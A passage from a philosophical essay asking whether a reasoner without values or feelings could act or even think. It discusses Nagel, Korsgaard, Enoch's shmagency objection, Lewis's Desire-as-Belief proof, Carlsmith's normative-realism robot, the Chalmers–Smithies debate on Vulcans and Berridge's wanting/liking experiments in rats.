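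Humeans reply that Maria goes to the dentist because she is disposed to respond to the prospect of pain, and that such a disposition is what they mean by a desire. Nagel answers with a comparison to ordinary logic. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, will conclude that the match is off. We could say she also believes that conclusions of this kind follow from premises of this kind. But that belief can't explain why she draws the conclusion, because she would still have to apply it. At some point a thinker must simply be disposed to draw the inference. Nagel thinks some reasons for action work the same way, and that we don't need a desire behind every one of them.

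The comparison is a good one, but it fails when we imagine a mind without the disposition. A machine that never drew simple logical conclusions would soon be bad at everything, including forecasting the weather, but one without Nagel's disposition could predict just as well as one that had it. It could predict Maria's toothache to the hour, and its own breakdown too, and do nothing about either. So a different kind of mind could lack the disposition and still be highly intelligent in the usual sense, though Nagel could still call it irrational.

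Prudence may give a valueless reasoner nothing to do. Nagel's principle brings a person's later reasons to bear on what she does now, and a reasoner that will never mind anything may have no later reasons. Altruism looks more promising, since other people do mind things, but Nagel gets a person to recognise their claims by asking how *she* would like it if somebody did the same to her. Maria would resent it if a man trod on her foot and refused to move, so she has to admit that her pain gives him a reason to move. The cursed person could truthfully answer that she wouldn't mind. Remembering that she used to mind might be enough for her to recognise other people's reasons. Someone who had never minded anything would have to recognise them without having any reasons of her own, and Nagel's argument doesn't explain how she would do it.

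### Korsgaard on failing to be moved

Humeans often argue that pure reason cannot be the source of morality because it cannot motivate anyone. Christine Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, replies that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. She distinguishes *content scepticism*, the doubt that we can work out anything about what to do by reason alone, from *motivational scepticism*, the doubt that such conclusions could motivate us if we reached them, and argues that the second always presupposes the first. If we can work out what to do by reason alone, Humeans have no separate argument that these conclusions could not motivate rational people.

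Korsgaard agrees that a practical reason must be able to motivate. But Coleman explains in *Practical reason and the requirements of internalism* that, on her version of this requirement, reasons motivate only agents who are appropriately rational. Rage, grief or depression can stop a person from responding to a reason, even with the kind of reasoning that Humeans accept. A man may want to keep his teeth, know that he has to see a dentist to keep them, and still put off the appointment for years. We usually say that he is being irrational, not that he has no reason to go. Wanting an end doesn't automatically make a person want the means, so Humeans also depend on a capacity to be moved by reasoning, which people sometimes lack.

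It follows that if a moral argument fails to move someone, that doesn't by itself show that the argument is flawed. This seems right, and Korsgaard could say that in imagining the valueless reasoner, we have only imagined a being that reasons well *about facts*. If there are truths about what any rational being should do, then a reasoner that ignores them is reasoning badly, even if it can prove many theorems.

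But she argues only that *if* pure reason supports conclusions about what to do, Humeans can't object that these wouldn't move us. That leaves open whether it does. A Humean might also say that "irrational" is a rather mild criticism here. The man who avoids the dentist fails by his own standards, because he wants to keep his teeth, but the valueless reasoner has no aims for its actions to conflict with.

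### Aims built into action

Some philosophers, called *constitutivists*, try to find what Korsgaard needs in the nature of action. They hold that acting has a built-in aim, just as chess does. Someone who moves the pieces without trying to checkmate their opponent isn't really playing. Constitutivists hope to derive norms from the aim of action that apply to everyone who acts. In Korsgaard's own later version, to act is to make oneself into a unified agent, which she calls self-constitution. If this worked, an agent would be committed to the aim just by acting, whatever else it wanted.

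David Enoch objects to this strategy in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He imagines someone who is unmoved when the constitutivist tells him that his movements don't count as actions unless he aims at self-constitution. This person is happy to be a *shmagent*, who does something very much like acting but without that aim. Similarly, a woman arranging chess pieces in a pretty pattern isn't playing chess, but she has no need to worry about this unless she has some reason to play. So Enoch thinks constitutivists have to show that there is a reason to be an agent. They can't get this reason from the aim of agency, because he is asking whether that aim has any authority.

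The main reply is that nobody can quit agency as they can quit a game of chess. Someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already seeking and weighing reasons, as agents do, so the shmagent can't ask his question from outside agency. Enoch can answer that being stuck in a game doesn't give you a reason to play it well. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) defends constitutivism in another way. It rejects both sides' accounts of where the authority of agency's norm comes from, and argues that philosophers have considerably overestimated the force of Enoch's objection.

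*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* offers the further reply that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a father has reasons to feed his daughter whether or not he had any reason to become a father. But we already think that fathers have these reasons, and we don't need to derive them from the definition of "father". Constitutivists still have to explain why the aim of agency is like a father's responsibilities and not like the aim of chess.

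Even if one of these replies succeeds, it won't help a valueless reasoner. A valueless reasoner might print the sentence "Why should I be an agent?", but it would not prefer getting an answer to getting none. If action requires an aim, it has never acted, and norms for agents don't apply to it. An emotionless reasoner that spends its life on number theory, however, is an agent, so it would be subject to whatever norms follow from agency. Those norms might not require it to help anyone, and constitutivists have spent much of their effort trying to show that these norms have any definite content.

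### Can a desire be a belief about what is good?

Perhaps the simplest way for a belief to motivate is for certain beliefs to *be* desires. Lewis stated a version of this idea exactly and tried to prove that it was impossible. Let C(A) be the probability that a rational person gives to a claim A, and let V(A) be how much she wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Write A° for the claim that A is good. The theory, which Lewis calls *Desire as Belief*, is then

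V(A) = C(A°).

For example, if Maria is 70 per cent sure that it would be good for her brother to take a job in Oslo, her desire for him to take it has degree 0.7. Lewis ignores degrees of goodness to keep the example simple.

The proof relies on the fact that learning that A is true doesn't change V(A), the value of A. In the kind of decision theory that Lewis uses for desirability, the value of a claim is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is if the claim is true. Suppose Maria is waiting for a parcel. If it has arrived, there is a 0.6 chance that it contains a book, which is worth 1 to her, and a 0.4 chance that it contains a brochure, which is worth 0. So the parcel's arrival has a value of 0.6. When she hears that it has arrived, but has not yet opened it, the value is still 0.6, because it was already calculated on the assumption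 that the parcel had arrived.

Now suppose that Desire as Belief is true. Before Maria learns A, V(A) equals C(A°). After she learns A, it equals C(A° | A), the probability of A° given A. But V(A) has not changed, and so

C(A° | A) = C(A°).

This means learning that something has happened can never change how likely it is to be good. Lewis meant the theory to cover every rational state of mind, so the equality must still hold after each new thing the agent learns.

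A single piece of information can make it fail. Let A be "my brother took the job" and A° be "it is good that he takes it". Maria gives each claim a probability of 0.5 and treats them as independent. Then a friend who knows the truth tells her only that at least one of the two claims is true.

| | Before | After the friend's message |
|---|---|---|
| He took it, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He took it, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
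| He didn't take it, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He didn't take it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

At the start, the probability that taking the job is good is 1/2, both overall and given that he took it, so the equality holds. The message rules out the last row and leaves the other three equally likely, which raises the overall probability to 2/3. But the probability given that he took the job is still 1/2, because only the first two rows are then possible, and taking the job is good in one of them.

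If Maria follows Desire as Belief, she now desires to degree 2/3 that her brother took the job. If she then hears that he did take it, she has to desire this to degree 1/2. But learning A was not supposed to change V(A), so the theory contradicts itself. The proof doesn't depend on our starting from 0.5. It works as long as none of the four possibilities has probability zero, as Williams (2010) notes in *Counterfactual desire as belief*.

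### Ways out of Lewis's result

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest three ways to escape the proof. One is to replace Lewis's measure V with a measure from *causal decision theory*, which depends on what A would bring about, not on what it would be evidence for. Learning A can change this measure. Suppose a pill cures an infection and has no effect on people without it. Half the people in a town are infected. Nine in ten of them take the pill, and so do one in ten of the others. A cure is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. Your neighbour has an even chance of being infected, so the causal value of her taking the pill is 0.5. If you then learn that she took it, the probability that she was infected rises to 90 per cent, and the causal value rises to 0.9. Lewis's measure is 0.9 both times. The step in the proof where V(A) stays the same is therefore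 not valid for the causal measure.

Williams argues that this way of avoiding Lewis's proof works only temporarily. If you already know whether your neighbour is infected, both measures give the same answer, and a version of the proof works again for some people in that position. Williams finds one formulation of causal decision theory in which Lewis's original argument can't be stated, but he rejects that formulation for other reasons. He prefers to question whether a rational person could always learn a new fact without changing any of her views about good and bad. The friend's message seems to be a good example, since it is partly about a fact and partly about a value, and it is hard to imagine learning exactly that and nothing more.

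Byrne and Hájek's other two suggestions are that the proof applies only to hyper-idealised agents and that decision theory cannot express what the anti-Humean means. The first does little to help a rationalist, because her own claim is about what a fully rational being would want. The second is more plausible, but she then needs another way to explain how beliefs about goodness are connected to desires.

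Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that Lewis keeps the claim A° fixed while Maria's probabilities change. On some theories of the word "good", it isn't fixed. If "A is good" means "I approve of A", the sentence is about the speaker's state of mind and may express a different claim when that state changes. The equality could then hold every time, because A° would shift along with Maria's probabilities. Lewis saw this possibility and thought it too easy to count as a victory for his opponents. This theory also has trouble explaining disagreement. If John calls something good and Mary says it isn't, they seem to disagree, but on this theory he reports his approval and she reports her disapproval, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who take themselves to be alike in their basic attitudes can treat such a difference as a sign that one of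 them has gone wrong.

This may save the equation, but it would not give a valueless reasoner any aims. If "good" means "what I approve of", a reasoner that approves of nothing will correctly conclude that nothing is good. Another suggestion from Hájek and Pettit would suit a rationalist better. The *right* option for a person, they suggest, may be the one that produces the most good as far as she can tell. What is good is then the same for everyone, and only the probabilities differ from person to person. A valueless reasoner could in principle have true beliefs about what is right in this sense, though we would still need an argument that these beliefs must motivate it.

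Rationalists can also give up Lewis's equation without losing much. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, thinks that neither side needed it. In his view, a rational person wants things to the extent of their *expected goodness*, and both Humeans and their opponents should accept this. On a simple version, the person wants A to the degree that A is likely to be good *given that A is true*. In the case of Maria's brother, this probability is 1/2 before the message, after it, and when Maria learns that he took the job, so no contradiction arises.

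Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, notes that Lewis did not try to refute a stronger theory on which all rational agents want the same objective good. Campbell also tries to show that Lewis's original proof fails. He derives from Desire as Belief that the probability of A° is a conditional probability, so we can't treat A and A° as two independent claims, as the table does. But Lewis could take this as further evidence against Desire as Belief, because it seems possible to be unsure whether something happened and, separately, unsure whether it is good. Campbell also admits that Lewis had argued in earlier work that no claim could behave as this A° would have to, although that argument is controversial.

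So Lewis's proof is a problem for the theory that equates how much a reasoner desires something with how strongly it believes that thing is good, not for rationalism in general. Nagel and Korsgaard don't need that equation, and it would do little to support their view even if it were true. A reasoner that gave every claim of the form "A is good" a probability of zero would satisfy the equation and desire nothing.

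### A robot that wants only to do what is right

Suppose engineers leave out every particular value and build a machine to do whatever is objectively right. Joe Carlsmith describes a toy robot like this in *The despair of normative realism bot*. It assumes that a platinum chest inside Mount Everest holds an envelope containing a method for ranking all the worlds its actions could produce. The robot tries to make the world rank as high as possible, but it hasn't seen the envelope, so it goes by its best guess about what is inside. Carlsmith's envelope stands for moral facts that no natural science could discover. Some philosophers think nothing could be good or bad without such facts.

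Then the robot learns some geology and some history, its mining expeditions find nothing, and it comes to think there is probably no envelope. It doesn't do what it likes instead, because it was not built to, and any likings it has are only evidence about the envelope. It might ignore the worlds in which there is no envelope, because nothing it does there ranks higher than anything else. Suppose it gives the envelope a probability of 0.001 and thinks that, if the envelope exists, building a hospital is worth 0.6 and building a casino is worth 0.4. If there is no envelope, both are worth 0. The hospital then has an expected value of 0.0006 and the casino 0.0004, so the robot builds the hospital. It would make the same choice at any probability above zero. Carlsmith says he has met philosophers who think rather like this. They suspect that nothing matters, but they set the possibility aside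 because in that case it wouldn't matter what they did.

The robot can assign 0 to worlds without an envelope only if it is indifferent between the outcomes in those worlds. If it has no preferences about them, it can't calculate an expected value for anything. This corresponds to Carlsmith's other possibility, that the robot gets something like an error message and its thinking breaks down. Carlsmith admits that his description of the robot doesn't settle which would happen.

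The robot can get stuck even if it is sure that the envelope exists. Suppose it learns that its intuitions have no connection with what is inside. For all it knows, the envelope is as likely to rank casinos above hospitals as below them, so the two options tie. It would still have a good reason to keep digging, because if the better building is worth 1 and the worse one 0, guessing is worth 0.5 on average, while reading the envelope first would be worth 1, ignoring the resources used in the search. In Carlsmith's story, the robot ends up asking for money to find out whether there are platinum chests in curled-up dimensions.

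Carlsmith's robot is not a valueless reasoner, because its builders gave it one final goal, to follow the envelope. Without that goal, it could dig up the chest, read the method and correctly calculate that a hospital ranks above a casino, and it might still build neither. A rationalist will say that if it really understood the method, it would be moved to act on it. The example doesn't help us decide whether the rationalist is right, because the robot already wants to obey whatever it finds.

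Carlsmith doubts that he is like the robot. He imagines learning for certain that there are no moral facts beyond the natural world, and then finding a deer with its leg caught in barbed wire. He and a friend would free it, even though they would hurt their hands, because the deer wants to be free and they want it to be free. He presents this as a fact about his own psychology and accepts that other people may be different. The robot would have no such reason to help, because it only ever wanted the deer to be free as a guess about what was in the envelope.

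## Whether valuing needs feeling

The paperclip machine ranks outcomes without feeling anything about them, so valuing in the thin sense doesn't seem to need feelings. Philosophers who think that valuing needs feeling usually mean more by "valuing" than ranking outcomes. They would say that the machine doesn't *want* paperclips, and that an emotionless reasoner, having no affect, could not desire anything, even if it were as active as we are.

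### Goals without feelings

Suppose a philosophical Vulcan is an astronomer who has decided to map a distant star cluster. She believes the map would advance science, which she considers important. She divides the project into smaller tasks, such as booking telescope time, and does what she thinks will complete them. If clouds block one telescope's view, she books another. Chalmers calls this the standard functional profile of a desire, meaning what desires normally do in a mind. The profile doesn't include feelings, so he finds it hard to deny that Vulcans have desires.

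Someone might object that no conscious mind could be like this, because every thought feels at least faintly pleasant or unpleasant. Chalmers replies that many perceptions and thoughts seem neutral. He adds that if feelings can be positive or negative, it is hard to deny that there is a neutral point between them.

A more serious worry is that a being with no feelings would never be motivated to do anything. Chalmers answers that we do many mundane things with no associated affect. Most people who put the bins out get no pleasure from it and feel no dread beforehand. But a man who feels nothing while doing this would still be disgusted if he left the rubbish in the kitchen for a fortnight, and that may be why he acquired the habit. So an action can depend on a capacity for feeling even when no feeling accompanies it. Chalmers says that if motivation can occur without affect, it is hard to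 see why it couldn't occur without the capacity for affect. This is a reasonable challenge to his opponents, but he still needs an argument that it could.

In 1984 Melinda Vadas distinguished *affective* from *non-affective* desires, and Chalmers uses her distinction to describe Vulcans, who have only non-affective ones. Maria's desire for a slice of cake is affective, because she wants it for the enjoyment. She also wants to vote in a local election. She feels nothing about the prospect, but she judges that voting is important, and this judgment produces a non-affective desire. Chalmers suggests that we might call the two kinds "Humean" and "Kantian", though he doubts that the labels match what Hume and Kant thought.

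Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, similarly distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. The astronomer doesn't fit easily into either category. If attraction is a feeling, she isn't attracted to her map, but she isn't merely disposed to make it either, because she thinks it is worth making.

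Perhaps the astronomer has only a judgment, and Chalmers has mistaken it for a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection to theories that define desires by the actions they produce. Some philosophers think that wanting something is very different from judging it to be good, and that such theories can't distinguish the two if both can make a person act. On their view, the astronomer's judgment moves her to act, but that alone doesn't make it a desire. This would change how we describe her, but she would still map the star cluster.

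### Desire as a disposition to feel

Galen Strawson tied desire to being pleased when one gets what one wants, but he allowed exceptions, since some misfortune may spoil the pleasure. Smithies thinks that Strawson conceded too much. In his example, Barbara is watching a sport on television in a bar. She is depressed without knowing it, and she feels nothing. When the bartender offers to change the channel, she asks him to leave it on, and she still feels nothing when he does. Smithies says that Barbara remains disposed to be pleased when she gets what she wants, and that depression only hides this disposition, just as a wine glass packed in foam is still fragile.

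Strawson's version has a different problem, because some desires vanish as soon as we learn whether they will come true. Smithies imagines a woman who would love to see the same sport again, but who would lose interest if she learned either that she will or that she won't. She now wants to see it, but she would not be pleased to find out that she will. Smithies therefore proposes a *hedonic theory of desire*, on which to want something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure when imagining having it or displeasure when imagining not having it. The more pleasure a person is disposed to feel in imagining it, the stronger her desire.

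The pleasure must be *in* what a person imagines, not merely caused by imagining it. If thinking of rain gave a man a pleasant tingling in his toes, he wouldn't therefore want it to rain. The theory also offers an account of unrequited love. A woman who imagines that a man loves her back takes pleasure in what she imagines, while also feeling pained that it isn't true.

One of Smithies's arguments is about how we know what we want. You can find out whether you want another glass of wine by imagining it and noticing how you feel, without observing what you do. If desires were only dispositions to act, he argues, you would have to work out your own desires from evidence, roughly as you work out other people's. This is persuasive about wine, but Maria finds out whether she wants to vote by asking herself whether voting matters, not by imagining the polling station and noticing how she feels.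 The Vulcan astronomer could find out whether she wants to map the star cluster in the same way, so the argument fits affective desires much better than the non-affective desires that Chalmers attributes to Vulcans.

Smithies also uses David Lewis's case of a madman whose pain feels just like ours but has different effects. When he holds his hand over a flame, the pain motivates him to keep it there. It seems wrong to say that he wants the pain to continue, because he hates it, and his hatred doesn't affect his actions as it should. If that is right, being motivated to do something isn't enough for wanting to do it. But the madman's feelings conflict with his actions, and we judge what he wants by his feelings. A Vulcan would have no feelings that could conflict with her actions, so it is less clear what his case shows about her.

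Some philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire instead. In other work that Smithies discusses, Heathwood proposes that being pleased that something is so is just wanting it to be so and believing that it is. On this theory, the astronomer would automatically be pleased when she knew she had finished her map, so she couldn't be an emotionless reasoner. Smithies objects that Barbara wants the game to stay on and knows that it is on, but feels no pleasure. If he is right about her, he has removed one objection to the possibility of Vulcans, even though he thinks that Vulcans would want nothing.

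The hedonic theory seems to miss some ordinary desires. A man whose car has broken down wants a beer and has to walk a long way in the hot sun to buy it. He doesn't enjoy the thought of the walk. Smithies says that the man may still be pleased by whatever gets him nearer to the beer, such as finding a way round a parade that blocks the road. If not even that pleases him, Smithies accepts that he doesn't want to walk and does it only because he has to. Smithies treats a more difficult case, from Fred Feldman, in the same way. A man does his duty for its own sake and takes no pleasure in it, or even in the thought of it. According to Smithies, we may reasonably say that this man has no desire to do his duty and does it because he believes it is right.

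This answer requires giving up the Humean view, since the man acts on a belief without any desire behind it. It also means that Smithies's theory of desire, taken by itself, doesn't rule out an emotionless reasoner that pursues goals. The Vulcan astronomer could map her star cluster because she believed she should. Strawson's Aldebaranians also move around without affect, because of their M states. So neither philosopher gives a reason to accept Kant's remark that beings without feeling would not be moved by anything.

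### The man who turns on radios

An unfeeling agent might lack a reason to do what it does. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man, now usually called Radioman, who tries to turn on every radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn thought the man's strange state might explain his behaviour but did not "make the act sensible".

In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies makes it clear that Radioman acts on his beliefs rather than just twitching. He presses a button when he believes it will turn on a radio, but not if he believes someone has wired it to explosives. If we gave him better information about the buttons, he would press different ones. So Radioman passes the test that an ordinary thermostat fails. He values having radios on, in the thin sense, apparently without any feeling about them.

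Yet it is hard to see any point in what he does, even from his own perspective. Smithies argues that if you want something for its own sake, you have at least some reason to pursue it. Someone who prefers gin to vodka has some reason to order gin, although she has a much better reason not to if the barman has mixed it with petrol. Radioman has no reason at all to turn on radios, even when doing so has no downside. So he doesn't want to turn them on, though something motivates him to. Smithies thinks he lacks the desire because he takes no pleasure in the thought of a radio being on. In an earlier paper, *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss argued that feelings of attraction and aversion give us reasons because of what it is like to have them, and that desires give us reasons only insofar as they dispose us to have such feelings.

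Chalmers is inclined to say that Radioman does want to turn on radios, and that this gives him a reason to do so, though not an especially good one. But Chalmers doesn't need to be right about this, because the astronomer isn't much like Radioman. She thinks that mapping the cluster will advance science and that science is important. Radioman could only explain his action by saying that the radio was off, but she could give a reason for booking a telescope that would make sense of what she was doing.

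Quinn's diagnosis was closer to Chalmers's than to Smithies's. He said that to have a reason, he would need to think that what he was heading for was good, and he criticised theories that tie desire to pleasure. Smithies objects that this requires too much thought. Children and animals can act sensibly on their desires without any beliefs about value, and Huckleberry Finn has good reason to help Jim escape from slavery, although he believes that he ought to turn him in. These examples show that a person can have a reason without judging that what she is doing is good. But Chalmers needs only the claim that such a judgment is *enough* to give a Vulcan a reason, and the examples are no evidence against that.

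Smithies also argues against it by asking what justifies the Vulcan's judgment. If the judgment is unjustified, it can't justify her actions. Radioman wouldn't gain a reason to turn on radios by coming to believe, on no grounds, that doing so had some value. But if her judgment is justified, it rests on further reasons and only passes along the justification they provide. The astronomer might say that the map will help explain how stars form, and that this matters because knowledge is worth having. If we then ask why knowledge is worth having, she either is left with an unsupported judgment or gives another one, about which we can ask the same question. Smithies thinks pleasure can end this regress, because when I am pleased by something for its own sake, I have no further reason to be pleased and don't need one.

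Chalmers replies that we could use the same argument against mathematical beliefs. A mathematician justifies a theorem by other theorems and those by axioms, and somebody can always ask what justifies the axioms. Most of us don't conclude that her belief in the theorem is unjustified, or that she needs a feeling to support it. We might say that some beliefs need no further support, that intuitions support the axioms, or that beliefs can support one another by fitting together. He thinks we can give any of these answers for value judgments too, and that they are no worse off than mathematical beliefs.

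This seems to be a good reply to the argument as Smithies states it, because nothing in the argument is specific to value. He could say that axioms rest on intuitions, and that intuitions about value just are feelings. Then the astronomer's value judgments would have no basis. But he would need to show that these intuitions are feelings, which is close to what he set out to prove.

Pleasure also may not end the regress any better than a judgment does. Suppose Radioman now feels pleasure at the thought of every radio in the street being on. On Smithies's view, he thereby has some reason to go from house to house. Some people will agree, but others will think the pleasure is just a second odd feature of Radioman and ask what is so pleasing about the radios being on. We sometimes ask this about people's pleasures, such as delight at a rival's illness. Smithies can say that the delight provides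 a reason that other reasons outweigh. But someone who doubts that the delight provides any reason at all treats the feeling as Smithies treats an unsupported judgment.

Tanyi's *Reason and Desire* examines an argument that we desire things for reasons, and that our desires, like our judgments, pass those reasons on but cannot add to them. Ruth Chang offers affective desires as a counterexample, since she denies that they are always based on reasons. If she is right, a feeling can give someone a reason that she didn't have before, as when Maria simply fancies some cake. A Vulcan would have no reasons of this sort, but she could still have reasons that don't come from her attitudes. If knowledge really is worth having, then she has a reason to map the cluster, even though her judgment only passed it on. Smithies similarly says that his theory is compatible with moral reasons that don't depend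 on what anyone wants.

Smithies and Chalmers agree that Vulcans can act. Their dispute over whether Vulcans have desires grew out of one about *moral status*, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's travel. Smithies replies that a being has moral status only if things can go well or badly for it, which requires desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons. If Vulcans lack these, nothing can be good or bad for them. Luke Roelofs takes a middle position, on which moral status depends on having consciousness that motivates. This includes feelings but may also include beliefs about what is worth doing, so Vulcans may have moral status. Chalmers finds this much more tenable than requiring affect, though he worries that it still leaves out beings that think without being motivated to do anything.

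### Wanting and liking in the brain

Chalmers also appeals to neuroscience, where researchers have found that motivation and pleasure can occur separately. In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, produced the pleasure of food and other rewards. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) says that he did too, until rat experiments in his laboratory changed his mind.

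*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that most tests of pleasure require an animal to approach food and choose to eat it, so they measure motivation along with pleasure. A rat may leave its food because it dislikes the taste or because it isn't motivated to walk over. To measure pleasure separately, the experimenters put a little sweet liquid straight into the rat's mouth and watched its face. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, and they gape and shake their heads at bitter ones, much as human babies do.

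The experimenters then used a nerve poison to destroy the dopamine in two regions of the rats' brains. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that lost 98 to 99 per cent of it. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily and didn't pursue any other reward, but when sweet liquid reached their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. The reactions were not fixed reflexes. The rats gaped at a sweet taste after the experimenters trained them to dislike it, and they licked their lips more at a different sweet taste when given a drug that makes food taste better without acting on dopamine.

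Other experiments increased dopamine instead. When Berridge and his colleagues stimulated the dopamine system with an electrode, rats became intensely motivated to eat but showed no greater pleasure in the food. Smithies describes rats given amphetamine, which also raises dopamine. They ran faster towards sugary food but licked their lips no more often when they got it. Such rats may even work for food they seem to find disgusting. Berridge puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks when he means the two processes he measures, because either can occur with or without a conscious feeling.

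Studies of people, who can say how they feel, support the same conclusion. According to Berridge, drugs that block dopamine reduce how much more of a food or drug people say they want, but not how much they say they like it. Robinson and Berridge report that patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when apathetic about rewards. Some newer drugs for the disease act directly on dopamine receptors. At least 15 per cent of patients who take them develop compulsions, such as gambling or shopping, but don't seem to enjoy these activities any more than before.

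Some of the evidence from rats seems to conflict with Berridge's interpretation. Rats lick at a drinking spout in bursts, which are shorter when the sugar solution is weaker. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that some dopamine-blocking drugs also shorten the bursts, which suggests that the sugar has become less pleasant. Berridge's supporters can answer that a rat has to go to the spout and drink, so the bursts may reflect its motivation. People's ratings favour Berridge's interpretation, though they don't settle what is happening in the rats.

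If he is right, motivation and pleasure depend on different systems in the brain, and one can change a great deal while the other stays the same. This is a problem for the view that being motivated just is expecting or feeling pleasure, but it doesn't show that there could be a Vulcan. The rats without dopamine were nearly the reverse of Vulcans, since they still felt pleasure but pursued nothing. The rats with electrodes were somewhat closer, but they enjoyed sweet food as much as before. None of these experiments removed *all* pleasure and displeasure and left an animal still pursuing things. All the rats had also grown up with both systems, so we can't infer from them that an animal that had never felt pleasure or displeasure could pursue anything.

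The rats' "wanting" is also the wrong kind for the argument. Berridge distinguishes it from what he calls cognitive wanting, which depends on memories and on expectations about what an action will achieve. "Wanting" typically comes in short surges when an animal meets a cue for a reward, and it can pull a person towards something she has decided to avoid. The astronomer's desire to map a star cluster is cognitive, and it would have to last through months of paperwork without any such cue. An animal that rushes towards food it finds disgusting is more like Radioman, as Smithies himself says. He thinks such rats probably don't want the food at all in the ordinary sense, so he sees no threat to his theory.

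An experiment on salt may be the most useful one for Chalmers. Berridge describes rats that learned to associate a metal lever with a squirt of water about three times as salty as the ocean. They found the water disgusting and shrank from the lever whenever it appeared. Then the experimenters gave them drugs that made their bodies lose sodium overnight, so they badly needed salt for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled and licked it before tasting the salt again. So an animal can "want" something that has only ever disgusted it, and motivation doesn't have to come from remembered pleasure. Smithies can still say that the rats felt a new pleasure at the prospect of salt, and nobody knows how to rule that out.

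### Motivation by signals that nobody feels

So far "feeling" has meant conscious feeling. A valence signal can mark an option as one to pursue even if nobody feels anything, and some evidence suggests that such signals influence people. In a study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too small for them to report any pleasure or arousal. They pressed the cocaine button more, even though they said that both buttons gave only salt water and were worthless, and often insisted that they had tried the two equally.

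Berridge describes another experiment, in which people saw pictures of happy, neutral or angry faces that flashed by too quickly for them to notice. Their ratings of their own mood didn't change. But when offered a fruit drink, thirsty people who had seen happy faces poured more, drank more and were willing to pay more for it than those who had seen neutral ones. Angry faces had the opposite effects. The people may have had faint feelings that the mood ratings missed. If they didn't, something positive or negative influenced their behavior without their feeling it.

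Peter Carruthers thinks that all motivation depends on valence. He takes valence to be a single natural kind, a real category that scientists can discover, like gold, rather than a convenient label for a mixture of things. If he is right, Maria's desire for cake and her desire to vote depend on the same kind of process, and her judgment that voting is important presumably moves her only by giving the thought of voting a positive valence. Vadas's distinction might still describe where the two desires come from, but both would move Maria in the same way.

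Carruthers's view allows for some emotionless reasoners, because he also thinks valence can be unconscious. As Chalmers mentions, Carruthers earlier invented a character called Phenumb, who feels pain but has no affect associated with desires. An astronomer with unconscious valence signals could have every goal Chalmers gives her. Carruthers would have to deny that an astronomer *without* such signals could pursue anything, whatever she believed about the importance of science. We would expect the same from the model in *Valence & Normativity*, in which a thought lasts only if it gets a positive number.

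Berridge's results cast some doubt on the idea that valence is a single kind. If "wanting" and "liking" depend on different brain systems and can change separately, this raises the question of which one is valence. A defender could say that both are. In "wanting", the brain marks the prospect of food as positive, in "liking" it marks the taste as positive, and the first mark can be wrong about the second. This answer is possible, but it makes valence look less like a single kind, such as gold, and more like a function that several mechanisms perform.

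The claim that all motivation requires valence has different implications for other minds depending on what counts as valence. If any internal score counts, then a chess program has valence, and the claim adds little to the point that a chooser must rank its options. If valence is a particular process in animal brains, the claim is much stronger, but it applies only to animals. It would not rule out motivation without valence in a Vulcan with a very different brain, or in a machine whose goals guided it in some other way.

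## Whether thinking itself needs goals

The valueless reasoner at Maria's dinner couldn't decide about the wine, and perhaps it couldn't have worked out its blood alcohol level either, though we assumed it could. To do so, it would have had to think about alcohol rather than the kitchen tiles, and choosing a thought seems a lot like choosing an action. If every choice requires ranking the options, a mind without values might be unable to think.

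Mathematics is a good test of whether thinking needs goals, because facts about numbers don't depend on what anyone wants. The difficulty arises for a reasoner without values, whether or not it has feelings.

### Which theorem to prove

Infinitely many theorems follow from any set of axioms, and nearly all of them are worthless. Once a mathematician has proved that 7 is prime, she can infer that 7 is prime or the moon is made of cheese, that 7 is prime or 8 is prime, and so on forever. All these inferences are valid, so logic gives her no reason to stop.

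Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by taking any finite list of primes, multiplying them together and adding 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. Each step is easy to check, but it was hard to think of that number out of all the numbers Euclid could have written down. A mathematician therefore has a *selection problem*, because she has to choose what to prove, which steps to try, and when to give up or stop.

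In principle, a rule can do all of this. Imagine a machine that writes out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, checks whether each one is a valid proof, and prints the conclusion if it is. Every statement that has a proof will eventually appear, and the machine can run forever without ranking one theorem above another. It has no goal by the test we used on the thermostat, since it never compares the outcomes of its steps. So if doing mathematics just means producing valid proofs, a valueless reasoner can do it.

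But it would be hopelessly slow. With 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ strings of length 20. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years, roughly twenty million times the age of the universe. And 20 symbols are barely enough to state Euclid's theorem. The valueless reasoner was supposed to reason *well*, which in mathematics means finding good steps early.

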